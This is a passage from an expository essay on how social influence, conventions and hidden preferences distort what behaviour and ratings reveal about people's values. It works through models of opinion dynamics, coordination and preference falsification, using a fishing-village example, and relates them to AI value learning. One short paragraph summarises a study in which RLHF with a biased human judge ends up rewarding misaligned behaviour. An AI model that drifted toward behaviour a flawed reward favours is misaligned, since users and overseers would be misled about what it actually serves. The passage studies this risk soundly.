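Whether the initial opinions are the better target depends on what they represent. In *Countering Election Sway* (2025), each person has a fixed, private innate opinion and a public expressed opinion that shifts under peer pressure. If that describes the committee, the inversion recovers something close to private preferences and so helps with the accuracy condition. Friedkin and Johnsen, however, treat settled opinions as what people have come to think. The deckhands may have learned something from the skipper, and a system that reversed the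 change would discard what they learned.

An "initial" opinion is also only the opinion someone held before this particular discussion. *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) notes that an attachment to one's initial opinion may be the continuing effect of an earlier experience. The deckhands may have brought their views from another harbour, where other people influenced them, so the inversion removes at best the effect of one discussion.

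### Why the weights are rarely known

A learner could ask people to report who influences them. *Randomized opinion dynamics over networks* (2018) describes experiments in which Friedkin and Johnsen measured relative influence by having participants distribute chips among the people they had interacted with. This is practical for a committee but hardly for a country, and people may misjudge what influenced them.

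The learner could also watch opinions change. *Preserving Privacy of the Influence Structure in Friedkin-Johnsen Systems* (2020) shows that an eavesdropper who sees everyone's opinion in every round can usually work out both weights and susceptibilities. In an example with three people, five rounds are enough. The method doesn't work if one person's sequence of opinions is a combination of the others', as happens in the harbour committee. Because the two deckhands always hold the same opinion, the record would be the same if the skipper gave one of them a weight of 0.2 and ignored the other. Outside experiments, observers also seldom know when or how often people talked.

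*Learning hidden influences* shows that when the learner has only initial and settled opinions, many combinations of weights and susceptibilities fit equally well. For example, a skipper with λ = 0.5 who gives herself a weight of 0.8 settles on the same opinion as she would with λ = 0.75 and a weight of 0.933. This ambiguity doesn't affect the inversion, because both combinations imply the same initial opinion.

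The amount of data is a more serious obstacle. Even with known susceptibilities, the general method needs opinions on at least as many topics as there are people. Fewer topics are enough if each person listens to only a few others, but the number that guarantees success grows steeply with susceptibility. The formula in *Learning hidden influences* gives a roughly thousandfold increase when the most susceptible person's λ goes from 0.5 to 0.9 and nothing else changes. The learner would also need initial opinions on all those topics, and would have to assume that people listen to the same neighbours on every topic.

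When people give only yes-or-no answers, the size of the majority matters too. *Inference in Opinion Dynamics under Social Pressure* (2021) finds that an observer can accurately estimate people's inherent opinions from the ones they declare over time, unless there is a large majority. The minority then ends up declaring the majority's view, and the estimate fails. An observer can therefore recover the least from near-unanimous answers, although they look like the clearest data.

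### Bounded confidence

In both models so far, people keep listening to the same neighbours however far apart their views are. Bounded confidence models instead assume that people ignore opinions too far from their own. *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (Lorenz, 2007) traces the idea to two research groups that worked independently.

In the version by Deffuant, Neau and colleagues, in *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents*, two people meet at random. If their opinions differ by no more than a threshold ε, each moves a fraction μ of the way towards the other:

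xᵢ → xᵢ + μ(xⱼ − xᵢ)  and  xⱼ → xⱼ + μ(xᵢ − xⱼ)

Otherwise neither changes. In the version from *Opinion dynamics and bounded confidence* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2002), everyone simultaneously adopts the average of their own opinion and all others within ε of it.

Opinions settle in both versions. With a high threshold, everyone converges on one opinion, and with a low threshold, the population splits into clusters too far apart to influence each other. In simulations of the Deffuant model where opinions start out spread evenly over the whole scale, a single cluster forms if the threshold is more than half the scale's length.

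The starting opinions also affect whether a group reaches agreement. Take three people at 0, 0.2 and 0.4 who follow the Hegselmann-Krause rule with ε = 0.25. The person in the middle listens to both others, who each listen only to her. After one round they are at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, close enough that everyone listens to everyone, and in the next round all three reach 0.2. Without the person in the middle, the other two stay at 0 and 0.4 forever.

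The average is 0.2 in both cases, but only the group of three has members who hold that opinion, and all of them do. A learner that keeps only the average would treat the two groups alike, so it should at least record how opinions are distributed. The split is also less stable than it looks, because a newcomer whose opinion is 0.2 would reconnect the two sides and bring them to agreement within two rounds.

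One advantage of averages is that the population's mean opinion never changes in the Deffuant model, because two people who meet shift their opinions by equal amounts in opposite directions. A learner that wanted the mean of the initial opinions could therefore calculate it from current opinions at any time, without knowing who had met whom. DeGroot averaging preserves the plain mean only if everyone has equal influence. Under the Hegselmann-Krause rule, the mean can shift because people in the middle may listen to more neighbours than people at the edges do.

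### Axelrod's model of cultural dissemination

People also choose whom to listen to for reasons unrelated to the question. The political scientist Robert Axelrod built a model on this idea in 1997. Starnini and colleagues classify the model as part of cultural dynamics, a neighbouring field that studies shared values, norms and practices.

Each person has a list of F features, such as language, religion, music, dress and the Friday custom, and each feature takes one of q traits. At every step, a randomly chosen person meets a random neighbour. The person copies one of the neighbour's traits that they don't share, with a probability equal to the share of features on which they already agree. Two neighbours who have the same language and music but differ on the other three features have a 40% chance of becoming more alike at each meeting.

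The process stops when every pair of neighbours agrees on everything or on nothing. The population may end up with one culture, or with several regions separated by sharp boundaries. Which is more likely depends largely on how often neighbours have something in common at the start. If each of F features takes one of q traits at random, two people share nothing with probability (1 − 1/q)^F. With five features and ten traits each, that is 59%, and many boundaries may survive. With fifteen features it is 21%, so one culture is more likely to spread everywhere.

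The rule does not depend on a trait's merits. A village may take up idle Fridays because it shares a dialect with the next village, and an observer will then find the dialect and the custom together. This resembles the hitchhiking of neutral traits, except that here none of the traits needs to be useful. Lasting differences between regions are also weak evidence of deep commitment. In the model, two neighbouring villages with nothing in common will keep their customs indefinitely. But if both happen to take up the same song, people from the two villages have a 20% chance of influencing each other whenever they meet, and the Friday custom may then change.

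### When averaging improves judgment

The usual defence of averaging is that individual errors cancel out. Golub and Jackson make this precise. They assume that a question has a true answer μ, and that each person starts with xᵢ(0) = μ + eᵢ, where the errors eᵢ are independent and average zero. If every error has variance σ² and the group follows DeGroot's rule, the error of its consensus has variance

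σ² Σᵢ sᵢ²

Suppose the three committee members are estimating how much of the fish stock will survive the winter, and their errors are independent, each with variance σ². With equal influence, the variance of their combined estimate would be 0.333σ². With their actual influence weights it is 0.551σ², so the combined estimate is about as accurate as an equally weighted average of 1.8 independent estimates.

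As a group grows, its consensus approaches the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential person shrinks towards zero. If one person keeps 20% of the influence, the consensus of a million people can be no more accurate than an equal average of 25 independent opinions. Golub and Jackson show that a small group can also keep the consensus from approaching the truth if everyone pays it some attention, even indirectly. They also find that how fast a society agrees is unrelated to whether it is right.

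Social influence can also improve accuracy, as it did under suitable conditions in two experiments in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*. Unequal influence can help if the most influential people also make the smallest errors. However, Golub and Jackson assume that everyone starts with some information. In *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents*, many people start with none, and a person's influence is roughly proportional to the number of uninformed people who first hear of the matter through them. In one of the networks it examines, the consensus reflects essentially one person's information. Starting with no information seems common for values, because few people have a view on a new moral question before they hear somebody else's.

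### Whether the defence extends to values

The theorem applies only when there is a true answer that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Starnini and colleagues distinguish factual statements of this kind from opinions, which are subjective. The equations apply to values as easily as to estimates of fish stocks, but the theorem's guarantee of accuracy doesn't extend to values.

The dispute about Fridays is partly factual. If the skipper opposes fishing because she believes a weekly rest lets the stock recover, she may be wrong, and pooling many independent estimates would help. But if she simply likes a quiet day while the deckhands need the wages, they disagree because their interests differ, and there is no error to cancel. The consensus of 0.286 is then a compromise in which the skipper has five times the weight of each deckhand. Weighting their initial opinions equally would give 0.667,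 and a majority vote on those opinions would give 1. Measuring the three opinions more precisely would not help us choose among these figures, because the choice depends on how much each person's wishes should count, which falls under the authority condition.

Interpreting an average also requires assuming that everyone uses the scale in the same way. Starnini and colleagues point out that on a scale from 1 to 10, many respondents treat 5 as the midpoint, although the true midpoint is 5.5. A mean rating of 5.2 could therefore indicate mild approval or mild disapproval.

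Some philosophers think that moral questions have right answers. A less demanding view is that there is a conclusion each person would reach with full information and careful reflection. Either the right answer or this conclusion could serve as μ, and averaging might then bring a group closer to it. I think this is the best case for extending the defence, but it still requires people's errors to be independent.

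People who grew up with the same norms are likely to share the same mistakes, and shared mistakes don't cancel. If every pair of people's errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of an equal average of n people is

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If the correlation between people's errors is ρ = 0.2, averaging any number of their opinions is no more accurate than averaging five independent ones. Developers collecting preferences between chatbot answers might have raters work alone, which stops the raters from influencing one another during the task but doesn't remove errors they had already acquired from a common culture.

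## Models of how norms emerge, persist and tip

In the opinion models, people change their opinions because they hear other views. A norm can also last without anyone being persuaded, because each person's best choice depends on what the others do. Game theorists study this with coordination games, in which people do better when they match each other's behaviour and more than one convention can be stable.

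### A game with two conventions

In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose whether to hunt a stag or a hare, without knowing the other's choice. Catching a stag takes both hunters, and each then gets a payoff of 4. A hunter who tries alone gets 0. A hunter who chooses the hare gets 3, whatever the other does.

Suppose the hunters of a large village meet in random pairs and a share q of them hunt stag. A stag hunter then gets 4q on average and a hare hunter gets 3, so hunting stag is the better choice only if q is above 75%. The village has two stable conventions, everyone hunting stag or everyone hunting hare, and every hunter gets more under the first.

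The worse convention is nevertheless easier to reach. If hunters make whichever choice is better given what the village did last time, everyone ends up hunting hare whenever the starting share of stag hunters is below 75%. A village where 70% hunt stag soon has no stag hunters, although everyone would be better off if all hunted stag. Game theorists call hare the risk-dominant convention because it is the better choice for a hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt either animal. Hare yields 3 in that case, while stag yields 2 on average.

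### Which convention lasts when people make mistakes

People don't always choose the better reply. Young points out that they may be inattentive, want to experiment, or hold unusual beliefs. Suppose ten hunters each look at how the group divided last time and pick the better reply, but have a 5% chance of doing the opposite. If they all mean to hunt stag, three mistakes bring the share down to 70%, and next time they all mean to hunt hare. Returning to stag takes eight mistakes in the same hunt. Three or more mistakes happen about once in 87 hunts, and eight or more about once in 620 million. In the long run, the hunters mean to hunt stag in roughly one hunt in seven million.

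A convention is stochastically stable if the share of time a population spends in it doesn't shrink to zero as mistakes become ever rarer. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, and Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, worked out how rare mistakes select among equilibria. If each mistake has a small probability ε, the chance of leaving stag is roughly proportional to ε³ and the chance of leaving hare to ε⁸. As ε shrinks, leaving hare becomes ever less likely relative to leaving stag, by a factor of about ε⁵, so hare prevails because it takes more mistakes to leave, even though it pays everyone less. *Building Stable Conventions* reports that the risk-dominant convention is stochastically stable on any network of interactions if all mistakes are equally likely.

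That proviso matters. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) recounts a proof by Bergin and Lipman that suitably chosen mistakes can select any of the stable states. Suppose hunters who earn 4 are more careful, so that each of the ten errs once in 8,000 hunts under the stag convention but still 5% of the time under the hare convention. The group then means to hunt stag about 87% of the time. To predict which convention will last, we would need to know how often people depart from each one, and why.

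### How long the long run takes

In a village of a hundred hunters with the same 5% error rate, leaving the stag convention takes 26 mistakes at once. This happens about once in 370 billion hunts, or once in a billion years at one hunt a day. Stag is the less durable of the two conventions, but a village that started with it would still keep it for any practical length of time. The theory's long-run prediction is correct but useless here, because the village's starting point determines what an observer sees. In *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, Ellison (1993) concluded that history largely determines play in large populations where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else.

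He also found that mistakes can determine the outcome much sooner if people interact with only a few neighbours. If the hundred hunters stand in a circle and each hunts only with the two people beside them, one neighbour who hunts hare is enough to make hare the better choice, since stag then yields 2 on average. If two adjacent hunters switch by mistake, each gives the other a reason to continue, and the people on either side follow. Without further mistakes, the whole circle is hunting hare 49 hunts later. At a 5% error rate, such a pair appears about once in five hunts.

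So the stag convention could last a billion years in one village and about two months in the other, even though the hunters and payoffs are identical. *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion* describes the same mechanism more favourably, as a way for small close-knit groups to give a new practice a local foothold from which it can spread. A learner with data on what people choose, but not on whom they deal with, can't distinguish a convention that has survived this kind of selection from one that has never faced it.

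### Increasing returns and the Polya urn

A choice has increasing returns if it becomes more attractive as more people make it. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, by the economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), models this with two technologies, A and B, that improve as they spread. Newcomers arrive one at a time, in random order, and each chooses one technology permanently. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B.

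Suppose a person's natural preference for technology A or B is worth 5 points, and each earlier adopter adds 1 point to a technology's value. As long as neither leads by more than five adopters, everyone follows their own taste. But once A leads by six, even people who prefer B choose A, which extends the lead. From an even start, it takes 36 arrivals on average for one technology to get six ahead. The result is lock-in, a state in which one option is dominant and very hard to dislodge. If A leads by 50, a subsidy worth 5 points to everyone who picks B changes nobody's choice.

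After lock-in, the record shows every newcomer choosing A, although half of them would choose B if the two were equally established. With constant returns, the same people would keep splitting evenly, and we could infer their tastes from the record. Arthur warns against explaining the result by the winner's "superiority". In a later version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), Arthur adds that lock-in can become even more likely when people consider what they expect later adopters to do.

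The Polya urn is a simpler model of path dependence. An urn starts with one red and one blue ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. In the fishing village, this would be like new households arriving one by one and each copying the Friday custom of a random existing household. If the first ball drawn is red, the chance that red ends up with the majority rises from 50% to 75%.

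After n draws, the number of red balls added can be anything from 0 to n. Any particular sequence with k red and n − k blue draws has the probability

k!(n − k)! / (n + 1)!

whatever order the colours come in. There are n! / (k!(n − k)!) such orders, and multiplying the two gives

P(k red balls added) = 1 / (n + 1)

Every possible number of added red balls is therefore equally likely. After three draws, for example, zero, one, two and three each have a probability of 25%. The long-run share of red balls is as likely to be near 10% as near 50% or 90%.

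Yet each run settles down, because each new ball changes the share less as the urn fills. If an urn has 1,002 balls and 30% of them are red, the standard deviation of the eventual red share is only 1.4 percentage points. Random copying in a population of fixed size eventually eliminates one variant, but in the urn the early households are never replaced, so their chance choices keep influencing the share. An observer who arrives late can predict the village's future behaviour accurately without learning whether its people like the custom.

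### Thresholds

People also differ in how many others must adopt a practice before they will. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this in 1978 with a threshold model, which Ye and Zino (2024) present in *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms*. Each person adopts a new practice once the share of their neighbours who have adopted it reaches that person's threshold. Ye and Zino show that a coordination game is enough to produce such a rule. In the stag hunt, everyone's threshold for switching from hare to stag is 75%.

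Differences between people can make the outcome very sensitive to a single individual. Suppose the fishing village has a hundred households whose thresholds, counted in households, are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The first goes out on a Friday regardless, the second follows because one boat is out, the third because two are, and so on until all hundred are fishing. If the second household's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the first boat would go out alone and nobody would follow. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the number of boats at sea would fall from a hundred to one. A learner that inferred average willingness to fish from the harbour log would conclude that the two versions of the village had opposite values.

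In the basic threshold model, people never give up a practice they have adopted. The game-theoretic version allows them to switch back, and Ye and Zino describe an extension in which people also favour whatever they are already doing. If this inertia counts a fifth as much as the wish to conform, people switch only when more than 60% of their neighbours do the other thing. When each practice is followed by between 40% and 60% of a person's neighbours, that person carries on as before, so two people with the same preferences and equally divided neighbours can behave differently because of their pasts. Inertia delays the start of a change, but the extension also makes people readier to join a practice that has just gained followers, which speeds up the change once it has begun.

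### The naming game and committed minorities

The naming game shows how a convention can form when no option is better than another. Two people meet, and the speaker says a name for some object, inventing one if necessary. If the listener already knows the name, both forget every other name for the object. Otherwise the listener learns it. Repeated meetings can bring the whole population to a single name.

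A committed minority is a group that always uses one name and never changes. Wyse and Foxall (2024), in *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions*, calculate how large it must be to overturn an established name. In their model, ordinary people remember the last M names they heard and say whichever is more common in memory. They all start with B, while a committed share C of the population always says A. If r is the share of all speech that is A, the population is in equilibrium when

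r = C + (1 − C)Φ(r)

where Φ(r) is the probability that an ordinary person says A when a share r of what they hear is A. With a memory of three names, this is the chance that at least two of the three are A, so Φ(r) = 3r² − 2r³. One solution is r = 1, where everyone says A. Any other solution must satisfy

C / (1 − C) = r(1 − 2r)

The right-hand side peaks at 1/8, when r = 1/4. The left-hand side exceeds 1/8 once C is above 1/9 (11.1%), and then the only equilibrium left is the one where everyone says A.

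If the committed minority is 10% of the population, only about 7% of the other people end up saying A, but if it is 12%, all of them do. The change can also take a long time to become visible. In a simplified version where everyone hears three new names per round, with a minority of 12%, the total share saying A is 22% in round 5, 30% in round 15, 36% in round 20 and 98% by round 30. Someone who collected data over the first fifteen rounds would have good reason to describe B as the settled convention.

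The old name is harder to displace when people have longer memories, because a few recent encounters rarely change which name is more common in memory. Wyse and Foxall find that the committed minority needed to displace it is 31% with a memory of 25 names and approaches 50% as memory grows. With a memory of one or two names, any committed minority wins eventually. But with a memory of two, the required minority rises from zero to about 7% if people who have heard each name once adopt whichever they hear next.

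Wyse and Foxall assume that anyone can meet anyone. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, place people on a grid or in a network with occasional long-range links. Ordinary people adopt whatever was most common among their neighbours over recent steps. To tip the convention, a committed minority that stays put needs to be roughly 25% of the population, but if its members move even slightly, the required share falls about tenfold. Members who stay put rarely form clusters dense enough to convert the people around them. Moving lets them reach new neighbourhoods and sometimes gather by chance. When the committed members can move, denser networks require a larger minority, because each person has more neighbours who still follow the old convention.

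In most of the settings that Shymanski and colleagues tried, the minority convention took over completely if the simulation ran long enough, so the minority size that seems to be required depends partly on when the researchers stopped. Their fitted formula implies that doubling the minority cuts the time to full adoption to about a third. The simulated people have no values of their own and face no punishment for deviating, so the results apply more directly to a greeting or a spelling than to a moral conviction.

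Ye and Zino cite tipping-point estimates from 3.5% to 40%, so it would be unwise to treat any single percentage as the tipping point of a society. One laboratory experiment agreed with a prediction of about 25%, but that prediction used the experiment's own group size and number of rounds.

### What a learner can infer from a norm

Even complete data on how people respond to one another may not reveal which convention they would rather have. Compare the original stag hunt with a second village, where hunters earn nothing unless they match their partner:

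| Own choice | Partner's choice | Payoff in the first village | Payoff in the second village |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag | Stag | 4 | 1 |
| Stag | Hare | 0 | 0 |
| Hare | Stag | 3 | 0 |
| Hare | Hare | 3 | 3 |

If a share q of hunters choose stag, the advantage of stag over hare is 4q − 3 in both villages (in the second, it is q − 3(1 − q)). Hunters in the two villages therefore behave identically in every situation, even if they choose by the Boltzmann rule, which depends only on the difference between the payoffs. But compared with all hunting hare, all hunting stag would leave everyone in the first village better off and everyone in the second worse off. Choices show how a person ranks their own options given what others do, but not how that person would like the others to behave, which a system needs to know before it helps to preserve or change a convention.

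A learner does even worse if it ignores how the hunters' choices affect one another. If hunters follow the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, both villages settle at about 94% hare. A learner that treats each hunt as an isolated choice infers that hare is worth 2.8 points more than stag. In the first village, this is true only because almost nobody else hunts stag. If the whole village switched, each hunter would get one point more from stag than from hare. Learning what people want is also harder when they conceal it.

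A norm seen at one moment could thus reflect its payoffs, an accident of history, or a recent push by a committed minority. Comparing communities can help separate these explanations. Young expects communities with little contact to develop different norms even when their circumstances are alike. Variety among similar communities therefore suggests historical accident, while the same norm arising independently in many of them suggests payoffs or shared leanings. Within a single community, he expects "compression", meaning people's choices vary less than they would without the norm. Retirement in the United States continued to peak at 65 into the 1990s, although a change in the law in the early 1960s had largely removed the financial reason to wait until that age. A learner could easily mistake this peak for a widely shared wish to stop work at exactly 65.

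A recent push to change a norm shows up in records over time, if anyone kept them. In the naming game with a minority of 12%, data from before round 15 show a fairly stable majority for B. Data from after round 30 show near-unanimous support for A, although 88% of the population never had any reason to prefer it. A system trained on the early data would soon be acting on an abandoned convention, and a larger sample from those rounds would not have prevented this.

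How a population recovers from small disturbances is more informative. In the simplified naming game with a memory of three, suppose a visitor briefly gets a few extra people to say A. With a committed minority of 5%, the effect shrinks by about 68% per round. With 10%, it shrinks by only 25%, and at the tipping point the initial recovery rate falls to zero. A developer who follows the same people over time might notice such disturbances starting to last longer. A dataset that records each person's choice only once contains no information about recovery.

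## What behaviour reveals when people respond to one another

Two large fishing villages have the same boats, incomes and tastes, but 94% of households stay ashore on Fridays in one and 8% do in the other. To check the accuracy condition, a learner has to infer from these percentages what the households want, which requires a model of how strongly they respond to one another.

### Private preference and social pressure

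Brock and Durlauf (2001), in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions*, add a desire to conform to an ordinary model of choice. Each household says yes (+1) or no (−1) to staying ashore, and m is the average choice, so the share saying yes is (1 + m)/2. The private preference for yes is h, and J is the strength of the pressure to match others. Yes is worth h + Jm to a household and no is worth −(h + Jm), apart from personal reasons that vary at random. The Boltzmann rule with β = 1 then gives

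P(yes) = exp(h + Jm) / [exp(h + Jm) + exp(−(h + Jm))]

The average choice is P(yes) − P(no), which simplifies to tanh(h + Jm). In equilibrium, the average that households respond to must equal the average they produce:

m = tanh(h + Jm)

Suppose h = 0.05 in both villages. Without social pressure (J = 0), m = tanh(0.05) ≈ 0.05, so 52.5% of households would stay ashore. With J = 1.5, the equation m = tanh(h + Jm) has three solutions. The two stable ones are m = 0.878, where 94% stay ashore, and m = −0.834, where 8% do. The third, at 45%, is unstable. If households respond to last week's average, a village that starts at 40% falls to 38%, then 35%, and eventually 8%, while one that starts at 50% climbs to 94%.

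A learner that ignores J solves m = tanh(h) instead. If p is the share saying yes, its estimate is

h = ½ ln(p / (1 − p))

This gives 1.37 for the first village and −1.20 for the second. The first estimate is 27 times too large, and the second has the wrong sign. A larger sample would only make the learner more confident in both. If an AI system began to arrange crews without anyone knowing who had gone out, the learner would predict that 94% of the first village and 8% of the second would still stay ashore, but the share would move to 52.5% in both.

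How badly behaviour misleads depends on J, the strength of social pressure. Below J = 1, the equation has only one solution, and the majority choice always matches the sign of h, the private preference. Social pressure then exaggerates the preference without reversing it. Above J = 1, a community can settle on the side it privately likes less, provided h is small enough. For example, with J = 1.5 and h = 0.2, 60% of the village would stay ashore if left to themselves, yet the share who do so can remain at 18%.

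Biased judgments can do further damage once developers train on them. Mattsson (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment (Student Abstract)*, models RLHF as a game in which behaviours that earn more reward become more common. Under ideal conditions, training produces aligned behaviour, but when the human judge is biased, training rewards misaligned behaviour. The game is very simple, so it shows that this can happen but can't be used to estimate how large the effect is in practice.

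### The reflection problem

A learner that knows about social pressure still has only one equation per village, with two unknowns. Every row of this table fits the observed behaviour perfectly:

| Assumed J | h inferred where 94% say yes | h inferred where 8% say yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.37 | −1.20 |
| 1.0 | 0.49 | −0.37 |
| 1.4 | 0.14 | −0.03 |
| 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1.6 | −0.04 | 0.13 |

The economist Charles Manski named this kind of difficulty the reflection problem. A group's average behaviour is a blurred image of its members' behaviour, so an observer who finds the two moving together may be looking at a person and a mirror. Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, works mainly with a linear model. Leaving out a constant, it is

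y = Jȳ + γz + u

Let y be the number of Fridays a year that a household stays ashore, ȳ the average in its village, z its savings in thousands, and u everything else, which averages zero. Averaging over the village and rearranging gives

ȳ = γz̄ / (1 − J)

If all households in a village have the same savings, the data show only how villages differ. Suppose an extra thousand in savings goes with two extra idle Fridays. This would fit a direct effect of 2 with no social influence, a direct effect of 1 with social influence of J = 0.5, or a direct effect of 0.5 with J = 0.75. If savings vary within villages but have the same average everywhere, the average number of idle Fridays, ȳ, is also the same everywhere, and nobody can distinguish social influence from a constant.

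Manski finds better prospects between these extremes. Suppose savings vary both within and between villages. A household with a thousand more than others in its village takes one more idle Friday, but where a village's average savings are a thousand higher, its households take two more on average. The ratio implies J = 0.5, because each household's response to its own savings sets off responses among its neighbours.

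However, the same figures would appear if households responded to their neighbours' savings and not to their behaviour, perhaps because rich neighbours put on Friday entertainments. The two explanations lead to different predictions if the direct effect of savings changes. If it doubled from 1 to 2, a village with average savings a thousand higher than another's would average four more idle Fridays under the social influence model, but only three more under the entertainments model.

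All of this assumes that the learner knows whom each household looks to. Manski gives the example of a researcher who records students' ability, ethnicity and achievement but doesn't know whom they look to. The data will fit the hypothesis that students mirror the achievement of others with the same ability and ethnicity, and that their own ability has no direct effect. They will also fit the hypothesis that ability and ethnicity affect achievement directly and that students don't influence one another at all. Datasets of chatbot ratings seldom record whose opinions a rater cares about, so most value learners have this problem.

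### Separating values from departures from rationality

Social pressure is only one reason people's actions can differ from what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model all such reasons together. They describe a person by a reward function R, for what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains every bias and error. The learner observes the behaviour π = p(R) and has to recover both p and R from it.

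Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward. A skipper who stays ashore every Friday may want to rest and be acting sensibly on that wish. She may instead want to fish but always do the opposite of what would serve her, or she may want nothing and act from habit. The theorem holds even if the learner knows exactly what she would do in every situation, so watching her for longer can't show which explanation is right.

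The stranger explanations are hard to dismiss as more complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward together. Adding a few instructions to any such program reverses the sign of both, so the explanation that the skipper wants to fish but systematically defeats herself is about as simple as the explanation that she wants to rest. The habit explanation may be simpler than either, because it needs only a description of her behaviour and a reward of zero.

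If a system's worst possible mistake would lose it 100 points, then whatever plan it adopts, some reward function compatible with the behaviour makes that plan at least 50 points worse than the best one.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that program length depends on the programming language, and that one could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. They conjecture, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are more complex than degenerate ones. But the symmetry between a reward and its opposite is hard to avoid in any ordinary programming language, and it is enough to show that a general preference for simplicity won't identify what people want.

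People judge what others want every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as acting reasonably, which they can't have learned from behaviour alone. A developer can build such assumptions into a learner, but they may differ between communities. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. So a learner may separate values from mistakes by a standard that its developers picked up from their own culture.

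### Preference falsification and pluralistic ignorance

In Brock and Durlauf's model, people respond to pressure without necessarily hiding their views. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, studies preference falsification, in which people publicly express a different preference from the one they would express in a secret ballot.

In his model, 0 stands for supporting the government and 1 for supporting the opposition. A person with private preference x knows that a single voice won't decide the outcome, so only two considerations matter. One is reputation, which improves with the number of people already on the chosen side. The other is integrity, which suffers as the public position moves away from x. In a simple version where both count equally and S is the share expected to support the opposition, backing the opposition yields S + x and backing the government yields (1 − S) +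 (1 − x). The person therefore joins the opposition only if

x > 1 − S

Suppose everyone's private preference is 0.7, which leans clearly towards the opposition. Everyone will still support the government in public as long as they expect fewer than 30% of people to oppose it. If some event raises that expectation to 31%, everyone changes sides. Kuran uses this mechanism to explain why revolutions surprise even their leaders. According to *Now out of Never* (2011), which applies it to Eastern Europe in 1989, people who hid their dislike of their governments misled everyone, including themselves, about whether an uprising could succeed.

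The theory can be overused, because anyone who dislikes a popular policy can claim that its supporters are pretending. Sincere support and concealed opposition can produce the same public unanimity, so unanimity alone isn't evidence for one over the other.

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group privately reject a norm but wrongly believe that most others accept it. It differs from preference falsification, in which people misrepresent their own views. Someone who hides their views out of fear of a real secret police, for example, need not be wrong about what anyone else thinks. Under pluralistic ignorance, asking people what their neighbours think would make the learner's error worse, because their answers would repeat the mistaken belief. Researchers have measured such misperceptions in several real communities.

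### Enforcing a norm that few people want

Centola, Willer and Macy (2005), in *The Emperor's Dilemma*, propose a mechanism by which people enforce a norm they don't support. People who comply for the sake of approval worry that others will see through them, so they criticise rule-breakers to seem sincere. Fear of this criticism leads others to comply and criticise rule-breakers too. Such a norm would be harder to end than one that survives only because people overestimate its support, which one person speaking honestly might end.

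The simulation has 1,000 people, of whom five believe in the norm and always follow it. The other 995 oppose it, with convictions spread evenly between 0 and 0.38. An opponent complies if the share of neighbours enforcing the norm, minus the share enforcing the opposite, exceeds that person's conviction. An opponent also enforces the norm if this difference exceeds their conviction by more than 0.125, a margin added because enforcement takes effort.

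If everyone observes everyone else, five believers make up half a percent of each person's surroundings and have almost no effect. They also fail if each person has eight neighbours and the believers live far apart. One enforcing neighbour in eight exerts a pressure of 0.125, which can make the least committed comply but can't make anyone enforce. When the believers live close together, however, some opponents have three of them as neighbours. The pressure on these opponents is 0.375, enough to make those with a conviction below 0.25, about two thirds of them, start enforcing. The new enforcers put pressure on their own neighbours, and the norm spreads through the population and would survive even if the original five left.

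Oddly, the norm collapses if the simulation allows enforcers to become sincere believers. A likely reason is that sincere believers stop enforcing the norm once they see everyone complying, while pretenders keep enforcing it to appear sincere.

In this model, almost all reports of a neighbour fishing on a Friday come from people who would like the custom against it to disappear, though an observer would normally take them for its supporters. Developers who treat complaints and flags as signs of strong conviction could make the same mistake. How often real norms work this way is uncertain. Centola and colleagues used a simulation partly because convincing evidence that a norm's supporters are pretending may be nearly impossible to find.

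### Asking people in private

The most direct solution is to collect people's responses in private. Centola and colleagues recall the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, in which participants went along with a group judgment they knew to be false, but stopped once the experimenters assured them of anonymity. In the two villages, 52.5% would vote to stay ashore in a secret ballot.

Such a ballot requires people to trust the promise of secrecy and to know what they think, and Centola and colleagues doubt that they always do. It also needs a large sample, even though both villages look decided in the harbour logs. Distinguishing 52.5% from an even split at the usual 95% confidence level takes about 1,540 answers.

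Private answers may also fail to predict what people reward. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) uses PRISM, a dataset that pairs people's stated preferences with their ratings of chatbot replies. The relative importance people gave different qualities matched the overall profile of qualities in their evaluations, but on average had almost no relation to measures meant to capture those qualities in the text. Requests about length, however, helped predict how much weight people put on length. A sincere private statement can therefore be a poor guide to a particular choice.

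Whoever designs a question can also influence the answers, even when people respond alone. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), participants compared two short clips of behaviour in a task. Some also saw a score for each clip, either the reward collected during it or a measure of how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible. Their preferences fitted the mathematical model based on that score better than the preferences of people who saw no score. The researchers chose an artificial setting to find out how far they could influence people, so ordinary rating interfaces may have much smaller effects.

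### Comparing groups

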